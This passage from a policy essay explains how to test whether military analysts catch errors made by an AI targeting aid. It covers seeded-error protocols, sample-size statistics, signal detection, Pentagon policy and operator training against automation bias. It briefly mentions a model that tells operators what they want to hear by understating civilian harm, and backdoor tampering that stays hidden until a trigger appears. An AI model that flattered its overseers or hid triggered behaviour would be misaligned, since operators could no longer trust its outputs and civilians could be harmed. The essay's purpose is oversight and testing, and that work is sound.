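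### Running the test

A hypothetical aid finds possible missile launchers in satellite images and writes two lines of evidence for each. An analyst has about a minute to accept or reject each vehicle as a target. Testing whether analysts catch the aid's errors takes five steps.

1. Define the decision and the harmful errors. Here, the worst error is accepting a civilian vehicle as a launcher. A narrow definition matters because operators tend to use flexible software for tasks nobody has tested, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn about language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy". Testers should also set the passing scores now, before anyone has results to defend.
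2. Recruit the people who will use the aid, including those on night shifts and those who dislike it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) already requires representative users in cybersecurity tests. Ask them to do their normal job, not to hunt for the software's faults as the operators in the Air Force's MASH experiment did.
3. Give each analyst four sessions of 250 vehicles: with and without the aid, at one minute per vehicle and at 20 seconds. The fast session without the aid is necessary because an aid that does badly under pressure may still be better than none. Vary the order of the sessions so that practice doesn't favour one of them. All four take about 11 hours.
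4. Seed errors of several kinds in the two sessions with the aid.
5. Record which errors the analyst caught, which correct outputs they rejected, how long each decision took and how confident they were. Ask for a reason too, because an analyst who rejects a bad target for an irrelevant reason was only lucky.

The seeded errors for this aid could be of four kinds, each of which would put a civilian vehicle on the target list:

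- Wrong class: the aid labels a bus as a launcher.
- Stale data: the aid presents last week's image as current, but the launcher has left and a farm truck is parked in its place.
- Omitted fact: the summary leaves out a report that the vehicle belongs to the water company.
- Plausible invention: the summary cites an intercepted phone call that doesn't exist.

Other aids need other kinds of seeded errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. If an aid estimates such harm, testers should therefore lower some of its estimates. The best errors to seed are the aid's own past mistakes, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Testers should also vary the terrain and weather. Probasco and colleagues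 note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany.

The test covers only the mistakes that testers think of. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe tampering that leaves a model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. Security specialists have to look for this tampering in the model itself.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If operators miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* unrelated errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If operators catch all the seeded errors in a test, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 5 percent with 60 errors, or below 1 percent with 300. Each miss raises that upper bound.

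| Errors missed | Upper bound after 60 seeded errors | Upper bound after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

If a test requires operators to catch all 300 errors, operators who miss only 1 percent of errors will fail it about 95 percent of the time. To avoid rejecting nearly every good aid, a buyer should allow a few misses and use more cases.

These figures assume that whether one error is caught is unrelated to whether another is, which is not true when the same few people see most of them. Suppose one analyst in five never checks the aid's output. If the testers recruit five analysts and show each of them 60 errors, there is a 33 percent chance that all five check. They might then catch all 300 errors, although analysts across the force miss at least 20 percent. If the testers recruit 60 analysts and show each of them five errors, the chance that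 all 60 check is about one in 650,000.

A standard correction estimates how many unrelated errors a test is worth:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of seeded errors, *m* is the number each analyst sees, and *ρ* measures how alike one analyst's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *ρ* = 0.1, 300 errors split evenly among five analysts count as only about 43 independent ones, so a perfect score puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 7 percent instead of 1. Split among 60 analysts, they count as about 214, and the bound is 1.4 percent. The same problem arises if every analyst sees the same five errors, so testers should prepare a few hundred and give different ones to different analysts.

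### Why frequent errors make operators look better

Operators check less when an aid is rarely wrong, and a test usually contains far more errors than operators would see in service. Kahn and colleagues quote a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A catch rate measured with frequent errors is therefore probably higher than the rate in service.

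Making the errors as rare as they are in service would usually take too long. At one minute per output, 300 seeded errors would take:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs needed | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,500 | 25 |
| 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

An error rate of one in 50 is a workable compromise. It gives each analyst five errors in 250 vehicles, and the analysts shouldn't know how many to expect. Testers can also run a small extra group at one in five. If that group catches 90 percent of errors and the main group catches 75 percent, the catch rate will probably fall further in service, where errors are rarer. Testers can't predict from this comparison how far it will fall, but the buyer shouldn't treat 75 percent as a safe estimate.

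### Telling better judgement from more caution

An operator can catch every error by rejecting everything. To find out whether a new display has improved people's judgement or only made them warier, testers need both the *hit rate*, which here is the error-catch rate, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the false-override rate. Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones:

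*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. *d′* is 0 when a person rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. The first two rows below show the trusting and wary units from the earlier example, which had the same aid. The last two show the trusting unit after two different changes.

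| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting unit | 20% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Wary unit | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Trusting unit, told to be more careful | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Trusting unit, shown old and new images side by side | 50% | 1% | 2.3 |

The trusting and wary units are equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and differ only in how much doubt they need before rejecting an output. The instruction to be careful raised the hit rate, but only by making the unit reject more outputs of both kinds. The paired images raised the hit rate without adding false alarms, so they improved the unit's judgement. A commander may still want more caution, but can get it by giving an order, without new software.

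The formula assumes that analysts' doubts about right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The confidence ratings let testers check a result without that assumption. Testers first count only the outputs that analysts were sure were wrong, then add those they were fairly sure were wrong, and so on. Each step gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. If one display has a higher hit rate than another at every false-alarm rate, it is better at helping analysts catch errors, whatever the shape of the curves.

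### What current policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending it to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive would still not cover an aid that needs a person's approval for every strike.

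The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, and ordered a review every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary to ask about safeguards if a revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to have been public by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate". It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required without failure, which testers could measure without involving operators.

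*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be useful but could include only errors that somebody noticed. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version is less specific. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such rules.

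Some testing rules do cover decision aids. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is more relevant to whether people catch an aid's errors, because it calls testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical. But it is only guidance, and it leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

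The international texts are broader and less demanding. Kahn and colleagues quote the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, which says states should train personnel to understand an aid's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could do this by running a course without checking whether it worked. A UN expert group's May 2025 draft calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Detecting bias implies some measurement, but the quoted provision specifies no measure or passing score, and the draft concerns lethal autonomous weapons.

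British and NATO policy is similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the UK's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies anything a tester could measure, so a buyer who wants to know how often people catch the aid's errors should write the test into the contract.

### What to repeat after an update

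Much of the work that goes into such tests remains useful after a model is updated. The usual objection is that the tests are slow and a new model will arrive before the results do. This is a reasonable concern, since the Pentagon wants to be able to field new models within 30 days of release. The guidebook also acknowledges that rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalise from earlier results.

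| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Run it on the archive of past cases, seed errors of any new kind, and repeat the two sessions with the aid |
| The display or the approval step | The two sessions with the aid |
| The users | All four sessions |
| The region or type of target | All four sessions, with new cases and new seeded errors |

When the aid's model changes, testers can reuse the definition of the decision, the passing scores, most of the archive and the results from analysts working without the aid. Running the archive through the new model needs no operators and shows which mistakes are new. The two sessions with the aid take each analyst about five and a half hours. Sixty analysts could finish in a day if their units released them together, or within two weeks if six came each day. For an urgent update, testers could check for a large drop in the catch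 rate by showing five errors to each of 12 analysts, but the result would be too imprecise to replace the full retest.

Testers also have to know when the aid has been updated. NSPM-11 helps by telling agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A force could make a retest a condition of that approval. CSET recommends regularly recertifying units that use decision aids and sharing their performance data with testers, which might also reveal problems that build up slowly. Neither practice is routine yet. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects, in which three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding.

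### A sample acceptance sheet

This sheet is for the invented launcher-finding aid. At each pace, sixty analysts each saw 250 of the aid's outputs, five of which contained seeded errors. The test therefore covered 15,000 outputs at each pace, with 300 errors divided equally among four kinds. For each kind, a limit of three misses in 75 errors keeps the upper bound on the miss rate at about 10 percent, and a limit of nine keeps it at about 20 percent. The harm score counts accepting a civilian vehicle as a launcher as 10 and rejecting a real launcher as 1.

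| Measure | Passing score | One minute per vehicle | 20 seconds per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, missed | 3 of 75 at most | 2 | 3 |
| Stale data, missed | 9 of 75 at most | 5 | **27** |
| Omitted fact, missed | 9 of 75 at most | 8 | **24** |
| Plausible invention, missed | 9 of 75 at most | 6 | 9 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 3% at most | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Missed errors accepted with high confidence | 10 at most | 6 | **31** |
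| Median decision time | None set | 44 seconds | 17 seconds |
| *d′* | None set | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Harm per 1,000 vehicles, with the aid | Lower than without it | 38 | 63 |
| Harm per 1,000 vehicles, without the aid | – | 80 | 95 |

The decision is to accept the aid for planned targets, with at least one minute per vehicle, but not yet for targets that appear at short notice. The developer must show the date of each image beside the vehicle and list every report about the vehicle below the summary. Analysts then repeat the 20-second session with the aid, which takes each of them less than an hour and a half.

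Overall accuracy was 97.5 percent at both paces, so it would have hidden the problem. At the faster pace, analysts missed three times as many errors but rejected fewer real launchers, and the two changes cancelled out. The fall in *d′* shows that their judgement got worse under pressure.

The buyer's refusal to accept the aid for work at the 20-second pace is debatable, since even at that pace analysts did less harm with the aid than without it. If a unit had to do this work tomorrow, its commander would have a good case for using the aid anyway. The buyer can reasonably wait because the two failures have an obvious remedy and the retest is short.

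## Training operators and keeping their skill

Training might help the analysts who missed stale images at 20 seconds per vehicle, by teaching them to look for an image's date first and to notice when the ground around a launcher has changed. But training can't supply a date that the display leaves out, give a reviewer the authority to reject a target, or keep people alert through a long, quiet shift. Hawley, who led the US Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns, thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant for long periods.

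### What the Army changed after 2003

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. In a drill, the crew carries out a fixed sequence and instructors mark each step. This works for setting up the equipment, where the order never changes. But in an air battle the next step depends on what the track does, so a trainee can pass every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*).

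US crews also qualified quickly. By the same report's estimates, a US officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements in about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months and a US air traffic controller 28 to 40. The Israeli figure includes time in junior posts and on general officer courses, so the difference in Patriot instruction was smaller than these totals suggest. The comparison also doesn't show which country's crews performed better. But Israeli crews also had to pass regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

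Hawley's team proposed *deliberate practice*, in which trainees work through hard cases while an expert watches, explains why each decision was right or wrong, and has them try again. Unsupervised simulated battles are not enough, because nobody corrects the crew's mistakes. The cases also have to change, because after about three uses trainees recognise a scenario and start trying to beat the exercise. Adding the false tracks of 2003 to the syllabus could fail similarly if crews memorise them as isolated faults and still don't expect new ones.

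The team tried deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using prototype lessons, separate training equipment and expert operators as instructors. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could later acquire the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important than the equipment.

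By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors were teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute a track's label. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left hands-on jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

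Hawley was judging a reform he had campaigned for, but other evidence supports him. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, asked 20 Patriot soldiers about their earlier training. Three said it had never required them to work out how to counter wrong track labels, and three said it had only occasionally. The soldiers answered more than ten years after wrong labels had led to the deaths of three airmen.

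The same 20 soldiers then tried a desktop trainer that showed air battles frame by frame and compared their choices with those of a panel of experts. Average scores fell from 76 percent on the simplest problems to between 42 and 53 percent on the hardest. Afterwards, the soldiers rated their own skill significantly higher in six of 11 areas. These ratings are weak evidence of learning, because there was no comparison group and people who have just spent two hours on a course may feel more capable than they are. The trainer put all the data about a track on one page, so soldiers practised weighing evidence but not finding it.

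### Warning trainees or letting the aid fail

An instructor can tell trainees that an aid makes mistakes or let them experience its mistakes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested both methods on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check the system. For half, the aid worked perfectly in training. For the others, it missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenter told them after each practice session how well they had detected faults.

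In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Exposure to missed faults during training greatly reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The warned group also improved after the first miss, so they learned from one real failure roughly what the others had learned in training, but in a targeting cell that first failure could kill someone.

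Trainees can also learn to resist wrong advice, but they seem to need to experience it first. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested 88 students on a similar simulation and told them all to check every diagnosis. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave another wrong one at the end, 4.5 percent of these students followed it, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had seen only correct diagnoses. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

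Experiencing failures in one function of an aid doesn't seem to make operators more careful with its other functions. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. An analyst who has practised only on wrong labels may therefore still overlook a launcher that the software failed to mark.

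Checking more data does not always stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment, five had opened all the data that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Instructors could counter this by asking trainees, before they open the data, to say what it should show if the aid is right.

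In an aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One likely reason is that seeing a recommendation on the screen reminds people to be careful, but they get no such reminder when an alarm fails to appear. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so adding a second operator is not a substitute for training.

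These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students who had already seen the aid fail still made errors. The review is still a reason for caution, because the failure experiments tested students within hours of the training and don't show whether an officer would still check carefully six months later.

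### How skill fades

To catch an aid's mistake, an operator often has to do part of the aid's job, such as identifying a vehicle from its shape. A good aid reduces the practice that maintains this skill. For example, an analyst who used to identify 400 vehicles per shift might now look closely only at the 2 percent that the software marks as doubtful, which leaves eight to practise on.

In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) describe a Patriot battalion that called air-battle skills "highly perishable" in its training programme and gave its soldiers continuing refresher training. Their description doesn't include a measurement of how fast the skills faded.

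Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. If the software caused the fall, however, experts can lose a noticeable amount of skill within months.

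A study of airline pilots suggests that automation may put cognitive skills at more risk than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up fairly well, even though many rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Operators of decision aids depend mainly on cognitive skills, since they have to notice when the picture they are given is wrong.

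New operators may never acquire the skill, because an aid that filters the data hides the patterns they would learn from. Hawley and colleagues left open whether trainees should first learn the job with less automation. The medical and aviation results don't settle this, because the people studied were already experts.

### Does AI erode a commander's intuition?

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, extend the worry about skill to senior command. They start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers develop it by repeatedly making their own decisions under uncertainty. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers who defer to AI get less of this practice. They also argue that widespread use of similar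 models would make officers think alike, and that officers would not notice political choices built into the software.

The colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about practice. But finding a growth on a screen is a narrow task that doctors repeat many times and can score. A commander makes few comparable decisions, and often nobody can say afterwards whether another choice would have been better. The study therefore makes it plausible, but does not show, that commanders lose intuition in the same way.

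The article also states that people in high-stakes operations accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The experiments don't support one general rate, because task, training and display make too much difference. The West Point cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following wrong advice about an aircraft, while 74 percent of Bahner's students followed a wrong diagnosis. A high rate would show that people defer to an aid now, but it wouldn't show that their own judgement has deteriorated.

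A staff college could test the argument by randomly assigning officers to plan with or without AI for a year, then giving them all an unfamiliar problem to plan for without it. Instructors would grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. Either group could do better. An officer who used AI to fight a hundred simulated battles, with an instructor's criticism after each, might gain more experience than a peacetime career usually offers.

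### What forces teach now

West Point's AI teaching reaches every cadet, but the aircraft experiment could not show whether it helped them resist wrong advice.

The US Air Force is preparing to use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of only giving advice. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), the service will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with them. Permissions matter for training because operators can't stop an agent in time unless they know what it may do without being asked. But comfort is a doubtful goal, because operators who feel comfortable with an agent may check it less. A course could instead teach operators to trust an agent only as far as it is reliable, and measure whether graduates catch its mistakes.

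Other proposals aim to change institutions as well as individuals. Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, recommends combining AI education with people assigned to challenge assumptions, audit trails, and checks between agencies. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to make officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, argue against one another's plans, and keep a way of working without AI. These ideas are sensible but are still only proposals. A college could compare them using deliberately planted errors. Exposing trainees to failures has better experimental support, although the experiments were on students.

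### A programme for one unit

A unit with the launcher-finding aid could combine these methods. The quantities below are starting points to adjust, not tested doses.

1. New analysts identify vehicles from the archive without the aid until they reach the accuracy the unit needs. After that, everyone spends an hour a week on unaided cases, which is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If unaided accuracy falls, the unit increases the time.
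2. Before analysts use the aid on real targets, instructors make it fail without notice in each important way. It should overlook launchers as well as mislabel buses, present old images and invent reports. An expert explains each failure immediately, and the cases change before analysts can memorise them.
3. Failures continue on the job. The software slips one false case from the archive into each shift of about 400, much as airport X-ray machines show baggage screeners images of fictional weapons. It must block these cases from every target list and reveal them as soon as the analyst decides.
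4. Each analyst sees their own error-catch rate and false-override rate. Showing only the catch rate would reward people for rejecting everything. One false case per shift gives about 20 a month, and an analyst who catches 15 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. Three months of results are a fairer basis for deciding who needs more practice.
5. After an update, analysts work through cases that only the new version gets wrong, then take a short test. Attendance isn't enough. When a Patriot unit prepared to test new software in 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares saw it complete training events without meeting its performance objectives.

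Operators also need refresher training after updates that give them more control. The Army later added a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew's explicit consent to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal reports that such changes altered how crews used the system and so created new training needs.

The unit also has to keep trained people in their posts, because an analyst who moves on after six months takes that experience with them. If most analysts still miss the same kind of error after repeated practice, more practice probably won't fix the problem, and the unit should ask the developer for a better display or give analysts more time for each case.
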